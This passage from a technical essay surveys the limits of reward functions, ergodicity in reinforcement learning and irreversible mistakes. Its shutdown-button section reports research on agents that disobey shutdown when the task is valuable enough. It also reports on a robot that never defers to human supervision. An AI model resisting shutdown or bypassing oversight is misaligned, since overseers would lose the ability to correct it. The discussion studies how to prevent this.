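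$$V_{12} + V_{21} = V_{11} + V_{22}$$

The designer wants both policies on the left to be better than both policies on the right, which would make the left side larger. No reward can achieve this, because the reward for an action in one state does not depend on what the agent does in the other.

If the only unacceptable policy is to use action 2 in both states, a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2 ranks that policy last. But it also ranks the three acceptable policies unequally. The same equation helps to show that no reward can make those three exactly equal while keeping the unacceptable one below them.

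Abel and colleagues also give a fast method for finding a suitable reward or proving that none exists. A policy's value is a sum of the rewards, weighted by how often the policy leads to each step, so the designer's demands become linear equations and inequalities that a computer can solve. They tried the method on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and failures became more common as the acceptable policies became less similar to each other. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who is unsure where the agent will operate may therefore be unable to find a reward that works, even if the task is expressible in each possible environment.

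Memory helps here too. A robot on the grid that remembers the direction of its first move can receive a reward of 0 for each move in that direction and −1 for any other. But Bowling and colleagues object to defining goals by policies at all. If the designer has already listed the acceptable policies, the designer has done the work that requires intelligence, and the agent only has to execute one of them. This is a fair objection to treating the list as a general theory of goals, but it is weaker when the designer wants to rule out a few kinds of behaviour and leave the rest to the agent.

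Other ways of specifying goals also have gaps. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares per-step rewards with average rewards and with linear temporal logic, a language for statements such as "this will happen eventually" or "this will never happen". Temporal logic can state that the robot picks exactly one apple. But when neither the policy nor the environment involves chance, a policy either satisfies such a statement or doesn't, so the statement can't rank three policies as good, better and best. Average rewards ignore anything that happens only finitely often, such as picking the first apple. Each of the three can express some rankings of policies that at least one of the others cannot.

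Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, find that a reward for the current step cannot express most tasks in each of three classes: tasks with several objectives, tasks that involve an attitude to risk, and tasks about what the agent could do. A task in the last class might require that a robot always be able to return to its starting point, whether or not it ever does.

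### Why the discount has to vary

Expressing the goal of getting at least one apple requires two discount factors, 1 before the first apple and 0 after it. Pitis argues that a single discount factor is too restrictive even for an agent with no such target, such as the walker on the cliff, whose utilities no fixed discount factor can reproduce.

Going straight down to the low path has a utility of 80 from the middle path and 70 from the high path. Waiting one step first lowers each utility by 10. With a fixed discount factor $\gamma$, the reward for a step along the middle path must then be $70 - 80\gamma$, and the reward for a step along the high path must be $60 - 70\gamma$. The middle path's reward is larger by $10(1-\gamma)$, so for every $\gamma$ below 1, staying on the middle path forever is better than staying on the high path forever. This contradicts the intended preference for staying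 on the high path, which has a utility of 50.

Using a separate discount for each path removes the contradiction. Suppose a step along the middle path has a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875, and a step along the high path has a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5. Waiting one step before going down is then worth $0.875 \times 80 = 70$ on the middle path and $25 + 0.5 \times 70 = 60$ on the high path, as required. Staying on the high path forever is worth $25/(1-0.5) = 50$.

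Pitis derives this form of discounting from an axiom of dynamic consistency, which requires an agent to rank plans for what follows an action the same way before and after taking that action. The utilities before and after are then two scales for the same preferences, like Celsius and Fahrenheit, so they can differ only in their zero and their unit. The change of zero is the reward and the change of unit is the discount. The argument does not require the discount to be the same everywhere, or even to be below 1. For example, if a walker who tries to stay on the high path slips to the middle path half the time, the discount there could be 1.2. The value $U$ of trying to stay, and going down to the low path after a slip, satisfies $U = 25 + 1.2\,(0.5\,U + 0.5 \times 80)$, so it is 182.5. It is finite because the walker slips often enough. Bowling and colleagues exclude discounts above 1.

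Pitis also proved that for any fixed discount factor below 1, some reward function makes the truly best policy optimal and gives it the correct value. But to write that function down, the designer must already know the value of acting optimally from every state. The function may also rank inferior policies in the wrong order, which matters because an agent in a complicated environment will probably never find the best policy and will have to choose among the others.

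### Stakes that no real number can match

All the goals so far assign each history a real number. Alexander (2020), in *The Archimedean trap*, argues that some goals need other kinds of number. Real numbers have the Archimedean property, which means that any positive number, added to itself enough times, exceeds any other number. One example is an endless series of surgical mistakes, each significantly worse than the one before, but all significantly better than killing the patient. If "significantly worse" always means a penalty larger by at least some fixed real number, the penalties eventually exceed the penalty for killing the patient.

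Penalties of 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, with 1 for death, would keep the right order. But the gaps between them shrink towards zero, so a small measurement error would eventually hide the difference between one mistake and the next.

Using a very large number for the worst outcome may not be enough, as Alexander argues with an example of two buttons. The red button always gives a reward of 1. The blue button gives an infinite reward on presses 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and nothing on the presses in between. If the designer replaces the infinite reward with 1,000,000, the agent does well for a long time. But after press 1,048,576, the next blue reward is another 1,048,576 presses away, and pressing the red button would earn more in that time. The designer could make the blue rewards double along with the waiting times, but would have to understand the environment well enough to build the right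 behaviour into the rewards.

Alexander considers several larger number systems. The simplest adds an infinitely small number $\varepsilon$ and its powers, so that $1/\varepsilon$ exceeds every real number. This system would be practical for many tasks but still could not rank everything Alexander wants to rank. Conway's surreal numbers could, but they are very hard to compute with. Learning from comparisons between options avoids the need to choose a number system.

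Expected utility theory does not require a fixed gap, only numbers that rank lotteries correctly. The penalties 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and 1 can do that for a surgeon who would accept some tiny risk of the patient's death to avoid one of the lesser mistakes. Real numbers fail only if the surgeon would accept no such risk, which violates the continuity axiom. Refusing all such risk is impractical because two operations almost never carry exactly the same risk of death. A surgeon who puts survival strictly first would choose the safer one even if the risks differed by only one in a billion, without considering pain.

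Alexander concludes that learning from real-valued rewards will probably not lead to artificial general intelligence, because a generally intelligent agent should be able to attempt tasks with infinite stakes. This doesn't follow, because an agent can understand and attempt a task even if its rewards don't have the same structure as the task. For example, a mathematician on an ordinary salary can study infinite sets.

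*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) applies strict priorities to the more practical problem of designing an AI agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does nothing to cause or prevent the pressing, and otherwise works competently. An agent that adds up the value of its task and the value of obeying will disobey whenever the task is valuable enough. The paper therefore proposes a lexicographic utility, which compares options first by whether they respect the shutdown instruction and considers the task only to break ties. The preference also has to depend on the instruction, so that an agent told to stay on prefers to stay on.

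This ensures that no task can outweigh obedience, but the surgeon's problem returns if the agent is uncertain. Any action may slightly change the chance that the agent misses an instruction, and without ties in obedience, the task never affects the agent's choice. The designer could treat differences below one in a million as ties. But many such differences can add up to a large one, so the agent could move from a safe plan to a dangerous one through a series of steps that each look harmless.

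### Options that cannot be compared

Benavoli and colleagues also want to drop completeness, the axiom that any two options are comparable. Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers is better, and usually require them to choose. Suppose one answer scores 8 for helpfulness and 2 for caution, and another scores 3 and 6. Someone who gives helpfulness a weight of $w$ and caution a weight of $1-w$ prefers the more helpful answer if $w$ is above 4/9. If $w$ drifts between 0.3 and 0.6, they will sometimes choose one answer and sometimes the other.

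A program that assumes the person has a single utility and makes random errors will rate the two answers about equally good. But the answers are very different, and the person has no way to trade one quality against the other. If the answers were equally good, a slight improvement to either would settle the choice. Here, raising the first answer's helpfulness from 8 to 8.1 hardly moves the threshold, and the person keeps reversing their choice.

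A robot that mistakes incomparability for error will undervalue human supervision. In the model that Benavoli and colleagues use, a robot can carry out its own proposal, do nothing, or let a human decide. If the human makes no errors, deferring to them is never worse for the robot than acting alone. If the human does make errors, the robot has a reason to defer only when it is uncertain what the human wants. Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which a robot learned from 30 error-prone choices, and a robot that relied on a single best estimate never deferred.

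The usual argument for completeness is a money pump. Suppose a museum owns a manuscript and can't compare it with a certain painting. A torn page would make the manuscript worse, but the museum still couldn't compare it with the painting. A dealer offers the painting for the intact manuscript, and the museum may accept because it prefers neither. The dealer then offers an otherwise identical manuscript with a torn page for the painting, and the museum may accept again. It now has something strictly worse than what it started with.

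This money pump is weaker than the one for cyclic preferences. An agent with cyclic preferences prefers what it gets in every trade, whereas the museum only lacks a reason to refuse. The museum can protect itself by never accepting anything worse than an item it has already given up, and it can follow this rule without comparing the manuscript and the painting.

However, the rule makes the museum's choices depend on its past. A museum that inherited the painting is allowed to trade it for the torn manuscript, while one that gave up the intact manuscript for the same painting is not. The goal of exactly one apple depends on the past in the same way, and few people would call the nurse irrational for asking whether the patient has already had a dose. These examples weaken the objection, which a defender of completeness will raise, that past trades are over and should not matter. The museum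 could also pick one acceptable ranking of the items and keep to it. It would then act as if its preferences were complete, though its values gave it no reason to choose that ranking over another acceptable one.

### An irrational goal or a narrow formalism?

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to the sentences of a language and preferences between policies to their meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and different rewards can have the same meaning. For example, a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours might add a reward for each improvement on the previous day's time. The best training plan stays the same only if the runner also adds a matching penalty for each slower time. Without that penalty, the best plan is to slow down and improve over and over.

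On this view, a goal that fails the fifth axiom may simply be one that per-step rewards cannot express. Abel and Ho list richer languages for goals, including average rewards, constraints and strict priorities. Per-step rewards remain attractive because they let an agent plan efficiently, by calculating the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it. Comparing these languages does not settle which goals are rational, and Abel and Ho leave open which axioms a goal should obey.

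One reasonable test of a goal is whether an agent that acts on it defeats its own purposes. The goal of exactly one apple passes because it has a utility for every history, so the robot can maximize expected utility from beginning to end without regretting its plan. The goal fails the fifth axiom only while the description of each step leaves out something the goal depends on. An agent with strict priorities also passes. It may neglect almost everything it values, but its preferences are transitive and satisfy independence, so nobody can offer it a series of swaps, each of which it prefers, that returns it to where it started.

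A limit on expected risk is harder to defend. In an example with numbers from Bowling and colleagues, a dangerous action gains 1 and has a safety score of −1, while a safe action gains 0 and has a safety score of 1. The agent's goal is to maximize expected gain while keeping expected safety at 0 or above. Its best policy is to toss a fair coin between the two actions, which gives an expected gain of 1/2 and an expected safety of 0. If the coin selects the dangerous action, taking it would mean a certain safety score of −1, which the limit forbids, so the agent prefers to toss again. If the coin selects the safe action, the agent also prefers to toss again, because a new toss has an expected gain of 1/2 and the safe action gains nothing. An agent that reapplies its goal after every toss therefore never acts, provided that tossing carries no penalty.

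Bowling and colleagues call the principle at stake sequential consistency. If one continuation is better than another as part of a plan, it must still be better once the events leading up to it have happened. The principle follows from independence, but they consider it much harder to reject than independence. The agent could commit in advance to obeying the coin. But whenever the coin selected the dangerous action, the agent would have to take an action that violates its own goal when that goal is applied to its actual situation.

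## The delivery robot and the coin game: when averages over many agents mislead one agent

Even when rewards represent a goal correctly, their expected sum can be a poor guide for an agent that lives only once. If a few very lucky outcomes account for most of the average, the policy with the highest expected reward may ruin nearly every agent that follows it.

Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, examine when this can happen. They call a reward process ergodic if the average reward at any given step, taken over infinitely many agents with the same policy, equals the average reward that one agent collects over an infinitely long life:

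$$\lim_{N\to\infty} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_t^{(j)} \;=\; \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} r_k^{(i)}$$

Here $r_t^{(j)}$ is the reward of agent $j$ at step $t$. The equation must hold for every step $t$ and, with probability 1, for every agent $i$. A weaker version, asymptotic ergodicity, requires the two averages to agree only in the distant future, when the agents' starting points no longer matter.

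Many textbook problems satisfy the weaker version. For a fixed policy in an MDP with finitely many states, it holds if the agent always ends up moving among the same group of states, wherever it starts, and does not go through them in a fixed cycle. It can fail if the environment keeps changing, if the world has separate parts that an agent can't move between, or if a reward depends on how much the agent has already collected.

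### The coin game

A simple example of the last of these cases goes back to *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014). A player starts with 100 and tosses a fair coin each round. Heads raises the player's wealth by 50 per cent and tails lowers it by 40 per cent. The reward is the change in wealth.

Each round multiplies expected wealth by $(1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05$, a gain of 5 per cent. But over a long game, about half of the tosses come up tails, and one head and one tail together multiply wealth by $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$. A typical player's wealth is therefore multiplied by $\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.949$ per round, a loss of about 5 per cent. By the law of large numbers, every player's long-run growth rate approaches this figure with probability 1.

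After two rounds, the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their average is 110.25, but only one player in four is ahead. After 100 rounds, expected wealth is about 13,150, while a player with 50 heads has 0.52. About 14 per cent of players are still ahead. More than half of the expected wealth comes from players with at least 71 heads, about one player in 62,000.

Now let the player stake only a fraction $f$ of their wealth at each round. A head multiplies wealth by $1 + 0.5f$ and a tail by $1 - 0.4f$. Expected wealth grows by a factor of $1 + 0.05f$, which is highest when the player stakes everything. The long-run growth factor of a single player is

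$$\sqrt{(1+0.5f)(1-0.4f)} = \sqrt{1 + 0.1f - 0.2f^2}$$

The expression under the root is largest when its derivative, $0.1 - 0.4f$, is zero, which gives $f = 1/4$. The growth factor is then $\sqrt{1.0125} \approx 1.006$, or growth of about 0.6 per cent a round.

| Share of wealth staked | Growth of expected wealth per round | Long-run growth of one player's wealth per round |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0% | 0% |
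| 1/4 | 1.25% | 0.6% |
| 1/2 | 2.5% | 0% |
| 3/4 | 3.75% | −1.9% |
| everything | 5% | −5.1% |

The engineer John Kelly published the general rule in 1956. Gamblers and investors call the stake that maximizes long-run growth the Kelly stake. Any constant stake above a half leads to ruin in the long run, even though a larger stake always raises expected wealth.

### How a learning program plays

A learning program doesn't calculate expected values from a formula, so it might avoid the mistake. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, tested this with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular algorithm that changes a policy in small steps towards actions that brought more reward than expected. The program could stake any share of its wealth. After 100,000 training games, they ran the learned policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds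 each. The median final wealth was 0.00025 and the mean was 115. A constant stake of about 69 per cent would give the same median, so PPO staked less than a maximizer of expected wealth would, but still too much.

When they ran the same policy a million times, the mean rose to about 48,000 because the larger sample included more of the rare lucky games. That is still far below the expected value, which would exceed $10^{16}$ at a constant stake of 69 per cent. The program was therefore optimising an average that could not practically be measured.

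### Three remedies

The simplest remedy is to use the change in the logarithm of wealth as the reward. A gain of 50 per cent then counts the same for a rich player as for a poor one, and the expected sum of rewards is highest at the Kelly stake. PPO trained with this reward reached a median of 5,645.

A designer who does not know the game can't choose the logarithm in advance. The 2023 paper therefore estimates a suitable transformation from a recorded series of returns, where the return is the total reward so far. If $v(x)$ is the typical squared size of the next change when the return is $x$, the transformation is

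$$h(x) = \int^x \frac{du}{\sqrt{v(u)}}$$

The transformation $h$ compresses the scale where changes are large and stretches it where they are small, so that all changes have about the same size. In the coin game, changes are proportional to wealth, so $1/\sqrt{v(u)}$ is proportional to $1/u$ and $h$ is the logarithm. With a transformation learned from a single game, PPO reached a median of 17,517. Both medians are well below the roughly 50,000 that betting a quarter of one's wealth each round would typically produce.

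The same method helped a simulated robot arm cope with a longer link than it had trained with, and slightly improved performance at balancing a pole. These tasks don't have the coin game's multiplying rewards, so it is less clear that non-ergodic rewards explain the gains. The method needs a complete series of returns before it can start, and it doesn't account for the possibility that the right transformation depends on the agent's state.

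Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, instead give the agent a weighted mixture of two aims:

$$(1-\lambda)\, E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] + \lambda\, G$$

Here $G$ is the long-run growth rate and $\lambda$ is a weight between 0 and 1. To estimate $G$, the program adds up $N$ successive rewards and takes the $N$th root of the total, keeping its sign. With $N = 2$, a total a hundred times as large counts only ten times as much, so rare enormous wins lose most of their influence. With $\lambda = 1$, the program learned a winning policy for the coin game. But the method works only with a finite list of actions, and someone has to choose $\lambda$ and $N$.

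The third remedy changes the training instead of the rewards. The agent faces the same choice many times within one training episode, and its wealth carries over between choices. Suppose it can keep its wealth or take a gamble that multiplies it by 0.6 with probability $p$ and by 1.5 otherwise. An agent that maximizes expected wealth gambles when $p$ is below 0.56, while one that maximizes long-run growth gambles only when $p$ is below 0.44. Baumann and colleagues report that repeating the choice within an episode moves the agent's switching point from 0.56 towards 0.44.

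The agent learns the cautious policy only because very lucky sequences almost never occur in training. The exact expected value of a long episode, which includes those sequences, still favours the gamble up to 0.56. Relying on this effect would be unwise in a game where lucky sequences are a little more common.

The average-reward criterion does not help either. Researchers normally define the long-run average as the limit of an expected value. This means they average over all games, including the lucky ones, before letting time go to infinity, so staking everything still looks best.

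### The delivery robot

Baumann and colleagues introduce the problem with a delivery robot that earns 100 points for each delivery and loses 1 point per step. A fast route takes 10 steps but leads through a crowd, where there is a 1 per cent chance on each trip that someone destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The fast route averages about 89 points a trip and the safe route 80. Baumann and colleagues conclude that these averages are misleading, because a robot that always takes the fast route will almost surely be destroyed eventually.

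However, these are averages for a single trip, and reinforcement learning normally maximizes expected reward over a whole lifetime. Suppose the robot receives its net payment at the end of each trip and gets nothing after its destruction, as AIXI's standard formula assumes about death. With a discount factor of $\gamma$ per step, the values of always taking each route satisfy

$$V_{\text{fast}} = 0.99\,\gamma^{10}\,(90 + V_{\text{fast}}), \qquad V_{\text{safe}} = \gamma^{20}\,(80 + V_{\text{safe}})$$

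Solving each equation gives

$$V_{\text{fast}} = \frac{89.1\,\gamma^{10}}{1 - 0.99\,\gamma^{10}}, \qquad V_{\text{safe}} = \frac{80\,\gamma^{20}}{1 - \gamma^{20}}$$

The two values are equal when $9.9x^2 + 80x = 89.1$, where $x = \gamma^{10}$. The positive solution is $x \approx 0.992$, so $\gamma \approx 0.9992$. Above this threshold, a robot that maximizes expected lifetime reward takes the safe route. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the fast route is worth about 4,440 and the safe route 3,960. With $\gamma = 0.9999$, the fast route is worth about 8,100 and the safe route 40,000.

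So the example shows the danger of looking only one trip ahead or discounting too heavily, not a fault in expected value. The fast route counts as asymptotically ergodic if we measure rewards per trip. Nearly every robot that takes it is eventually gone, so the average over robots and the average over time are both 0 in the long run.

Ranking policies by their average over time has the opposite defect, because it gives too much weight to small risks. If the fast route had a one-in-a-billion risk of breaking the robot on each trip, its average over an infinite life would still be 0, so the criterion would prefer a perfectly safe route that paid 1 point a trip. Every real robot eventually breaks down, so all policies would have the same average. Expected lifetime reward can weigh a small risk against a large gain. If the robot is due to retire on a fixed date, its best plan is to use the safe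 route until about 800 steps remain and then switch to the fast one, because by then it has less future reward to lose.

The coin game is a stronger example because a longer horizon doesn't help. Staking everything maximizes expected wealth whether the game lasts one round or a million, but the player's ruin becomes more certain the longer it lasts.

### Should time averages guide choice?

The physicist Ole Peters and colleagues have built a research programme called ergodicity economics on this kind of example. It began with the St Petersburg paradox, a lottery in which someone tosses a coin until it shows heads. The prize is 1 dollar if that happens on the first toss, 2 dollars on the second, 4 on the third, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds half a dollar to the expected prize, so the expected prize is infinite. Yet few people would pay more than 10 dollars for a ticket.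 In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli explained this by supposing that the utility of money grows like its logarithm. Peters (2011), in *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, arrives at the same mathematics without mentioning utility, by calculating how fast one player's wealth would grow if they played repeatedly.

Peters argues that an average over many agents matters to one agent only if it matches that agent's average over time, or if the agents share their winnings. If two players in the coin game stake everything, then pool their wealth and divide it equally after each round, their long-run loss falls from 5 per cent a round to 0.2 per cent. Three players who do this gain about 1.6 per cent a round.

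*The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2018) extends the argument to other kinds of growth. If gains and losses don't depend on wealth, an agent that wants the fastest long-run growth should maximize expected wealth. If they are proportional to wealth, it should maximize the expected logarithm of wealth. In certain cases in between, it should maximize the expected square root. An agent's utility function would then follow from its circumstances rather than its tastes.

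Economists had debated the Kelly stake long before. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971), Paul Samuelson called it a fallacy to think that the stake approximately maximizes expected utility over a long series of bets. In *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (1979), he conceded that a Kelly investor will almost surely beat someone who follows their own taste for risk if the game lasts long enough. But that doesn't mean the Kelly investor has the better prospect, because the size of the unlikely gains and losses also matters. The Kelly stake maximizes expected utility for a person with logarithmic utility, and people with other utility functions should generally choose other stakes.

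Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, shows the difference with a choice between shares and a safe asset. Suppose shares have an expected return of 7 per cent and a volatility of 20 per cent, and the safe asset returns 2 per cent. The fraction of wealth in shares that maximizes growth is $(0.07 - 0.02)/0.2^2 = 1.25$, so an investor who wants to maximize growth should borrow to buy shares. Under a standard family of utility functions, the fraction that maximizes expected utility is 1.25 divided by the investor's coefficient of risk aversion. This coefficient is 1 for logarithmic utility, and an investor with a coefficient of 3 should put only about 42 per cent of their wealth into shares.

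In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth investing*, Ziemba (2016) accepts Samuelson's mathematics but defends Kelly betting as a practical tool. In a simulation, 1,000 investors each started with 1,000 dollars and made 700 bets with an average gain of 14 per cent on the amount staked. With Kelly stakes, the median investor finished with 17,269 dollars, but the unluckiest had 18. Halving the stakes lowered the median to 8,043 and raised the worst result to 145.

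A stake that does better in the long run can also take a very long time to pull ahead. After 100 rounds of the coin game, a player who stakes a quarter of their money each round has only a 62 per cent chance of being ahead of one who stakes an eighth. That chance reaches 95 per cent after about 3,500 rounds. Someone who will play for 100 rounds could reasonably choose the smaller, safer stake.

*Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (Doctor, Wakker and Wang, 2020) rejects the claim that expected utility theory assumes ergodicity. The theory ranks probability distributions and can apply to a choice that is made only once. An agent does not have to experience the expected utility, over time or otherwise. This is right about von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, whose axioms do not involve repetition.

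In their counterexample, someone starts with 10,000 dollars and plays three rounds. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 each round, which leaves less than a cent. Process B multiplies wealth by 10 each round, except for a 1 in 10,000 chance of dividing it by $10^{200{,}000}$. B has a more than 99.9 per cent chance of producing 10 million dollars, but A has the higher average growth rate because the rare disaster in B is so extreme. Almost everyone would choose B. A defender of time averages can reply that B ruins nearly everyone who plays for long enough, but this game ends after three rounds. The example is equally damaging to anyone who thinks that utility is exactly logarithmic however small wealth becomes, since they should also choose A.

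The two theories are easiest to tell apart when the same agent faces different kinds of growth. Someone with 1,000 dollars might be offered an even chance of gaining 500 or losing 400. Under the growth rule, they should accept if every later bet has the same dollar amounts and they can cover early losses, but refuse if the amounts are always 50 and 40 per cent of their current wealth. An expected utility maximizer could also treat the two offers differently, because they lead to different futures. But if the bet happens only once, applying ergodicity economics requires assuming a way of repeating it, and the facts of the choice may not determine which way to assume.

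Meder and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, tested whether people adjust in this way. People chose roughly as if they had logarithmic utility when gains and losses were proportional to wealth, and roughly as if they had linear utility when the amounts did not depend on wealth. Ergodicity economics predicts this shift, so Toda's charge that it has no testable implications is too strong. Doctor and colleagues, who examined an early version of the experiment, offer another explanation. Participants made 312 choices in each condition and were paid only at the end, based on ten randomly chosen rounds. The final payment was harder to foresee when the rounds multiplied wealth, and people tend to be more cautious when probabilities are unclear.

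In *Expected Growth Criterion*, Lawson (2022) proposes axioms for ergodicity economics. They keep completeness, transitivity and versions of continuity and independence, and add an axiom that ranks streams of wealth by the long-run growth of some function of wealth. On this account, ergodicity economics restricts which utility functions an agent may have rather than replacing expected utility. In *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Ford and Kay (2023) reply that no general theory of decisions under uncertainty can leave out psychology. The growth axiom does seem to be a preference like any other, since someone who needs a certain sum for an operation next year has no reason to care about growth over an infinite future.

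The case for time averages is therefore strongest when an agent wants lasting growth and its gains multiply over a very large number of rounds. Expected utility theory leaves the choice of utility function open, but the structure of such an environment is a good reason to choose the logarithm. This helps designers of learning programs, who might otherwise use money as the reward because it is easy to count.

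It also matters whose goal the reward represents. Suppose a firm owns a thousand delivery robots and replaces each one it loses. Over 20 steps, a robot earns about 178 points on two fast trips or 80 on one safe trip, and the firm loses 0.02 robots on average on the fast trips. Unlike any single robot, the firm collects the average, so the fast route is better for it if a replacement costs less than about 4,900 points.

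## Heaven or Hell: mistakes that cannot be undone

A firm with a thousand delivery robots can replace the ones it loses, but an agent with a single life may not survive its first mistake. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls the simplest case the Heaven or Hell problem. The agent has two actions. One leads to a state where it receives a reward of 1 at every step, the other to a state where it always receives 0, and it can never leave either state. The agent has no way to know beforehand which action leads to which state.

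### Why no learning rule can guarantee a good result

Researchers usually judge a learning agent by its regret, which is how much less reward it collects than a comparison policy, such as the best policy for the true environment. If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, the average regret per step shrinks to zero and the agent is learning.

This would be easy if the agent could choose again between the two rewards at every step. It could try each action once, lose a reward of 1, and choose correctly from then on, so its regret would stay at 1.

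In the Heaven or Hell problem, there are two possible environments. In environment A, action 1 leads to Heaven, and in environment B, action 2 does. The agent has seen nothing before its first choice, so any learning rule takes action 1 with the same probability $p$ in both. Over $T$ steps, the expected regrets are

$$R_A = (1-p)\,T, \qquad R_B = p\,T, \qquad R_A + R_B = T$$

The agent's expected regret must be $T/2$ or more in at least one of the two environments. Tossing a coin gives exactly $T/2$ in both, but it sends half of all agents to Hell. One step after choosing, the agent learns which environment it is in, when it can no longer use the information. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (2016) uses this example to explain why algorithms with guaranteed low regret have to assume that the agent can get from one part of the environment to another.

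The same difficulty arises when a robot knows its environment but not what its owner wants. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that if the robot has no way of finding out, no policy is guaranteed to lose less than half of the attainable value. Even if the owner can explain later, that is often too late for a robot that has already had to make an irreversible decision.

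A Bayesian agent avoids the deadlock by starting with a probability $q$ that action 1 leads to Heaven. The expected reward per step is then $q$ for action 1 and $1-q$ for action 2, so the agent takes action 1 whenever $q$ exceeds 1/2. A belief of 0.51 leads to the same choice as a belief of 0.99. In most learning problems, a poor prior only slows learning because evidence corrects it, but here the prior alone determines a choice that later evidence cannot reverse.

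### Fears that AIXI never tests

AIXI's prior depends on the choice of universal computer, since this determines which programs are short. The choice matters little for prediction, where it changes the number of errors on a computable sequence by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that no such bound holds for an agent that acts.

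Their main example is the dogmatic prior. Take AIXI's ordinary mixture $\xi$ and any computable policy $\pi$, such as always doing nothing. Let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves exactly like $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$, and gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. The new mixture is

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

$\nu$ and $\xi$ make the same predictions as long as the agent follows $\pi$, so no observation can change their relative weights. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent remains 99 per cent confident that any deviation leads to Hell. On a scale where values run from 0 to 1, deviating is worth at most 0.0099. AIXI therefore does nothing as long as it expects doing nothing to be worth more than 0.01. In a task that rewards predicting bits correctly, a similar prior can make it stick to a policy that gets only every third bit right,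 although random guessing would get half right.

An untested fear also kept AIXI away from the cliff in the earlier example. That fear was justified and the dogmatic one may not be, but neither agent has evidence to tell which kind it has. A rule that made AIXI test every fear would therefore kill the agent at the cliff, even though it would free the dogmatic agent from its fear.

We can't exclude all dogmatic priors as unnatural by requiring that the universal computer and an ordinary one can each simulate the other with a short program. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the dogmatic computer needs only about 7 extra bits to run the ordinary computer's programs, and the ordinary computer can simulate the dogmatic one with a short program if $\pi$ is simple. Leike and Hutter also object that this requirement only moves the problem to the choice of the ordinary computer.

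They construct another bad prior for an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps. Each program begins with $m$ bits that determine which of the agent's actions the computer reverses before passing them on. All patterns of reversal have equal weight, so the agent expects the same results whatever it does, and every policy is optimal. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior that stops a version of AIXI with limited computing time from acting at all.

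These results undermine the claim that AIXI has the highest average reward over all computable environments, because the claim holds only when the average uses AIXI's own weights. With other weights, AIXI can score close to the minimum, and a policy of doing nothing can score close to the maximum. Pareto optimality is a weaker standard, which requires only that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Every policy meets this standard, because for any other policy there is an environment that sends the first policy to Heaven and the other to Hell when their actions first differ.

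### The price of trying everything

Leike and Hutter attribute AIXI's failures to too little exploration. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions Thompson sampling as a remedy. In this method, the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again.

The aim of such exploration is asymptotic optimality. Let $V^*(h)$ be the highest value the agent could still achieve after history $h$, and $V^\pi(h)$ the value of its own policy. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap $V^*(h) - V^\pi(h)$ goes to zero with probability 1 in every computable environment, and weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap's average over time does. Thompson sampling achieves the weak version. Leike and Hutter listed the strong version as impossible, but *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019)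 presents an agent, Inq, that achieves it, provided that the agent does not look ever further ahead over time. Inq explores more often when it expects to learn more.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that asymptotically optimal agents eventually meet disaster, assuming the true environment does not offer almost maximal rewards forever. Suppose an agent has pressed a red button three times and never presses it again. Some computable environment fits everything the agent ever experiences but would give maximal rewards forever after a fourth press. In that environment, the agent stays below the best attainable value, so it is not asymptotically optimal. The same argument applies to every finite computable plan in every recognizable situation that keeps recurring, so a strongly asymptotically optimal agent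 must carry out each of these plans infinitely often.

If each attempt at one of the plans has a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent, the probability of surviving $n$ separate attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this bound is about 0.00004 after 1,000 attempts. The agent can escape destruction only by losing the opportunity for it, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. They compare this to a mental hospital keeping pens away from its patients. The result is slightly weaker for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, whose opportunities for destruction may continue but must become rarer over time.

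The agent doesn't have to find the promise of the fourth press plausible, because the standard requires success in every computable environment, however absurd. One of the three recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and being bothered that he could never find out. A sensible agent leaves some questions like this unanswered.

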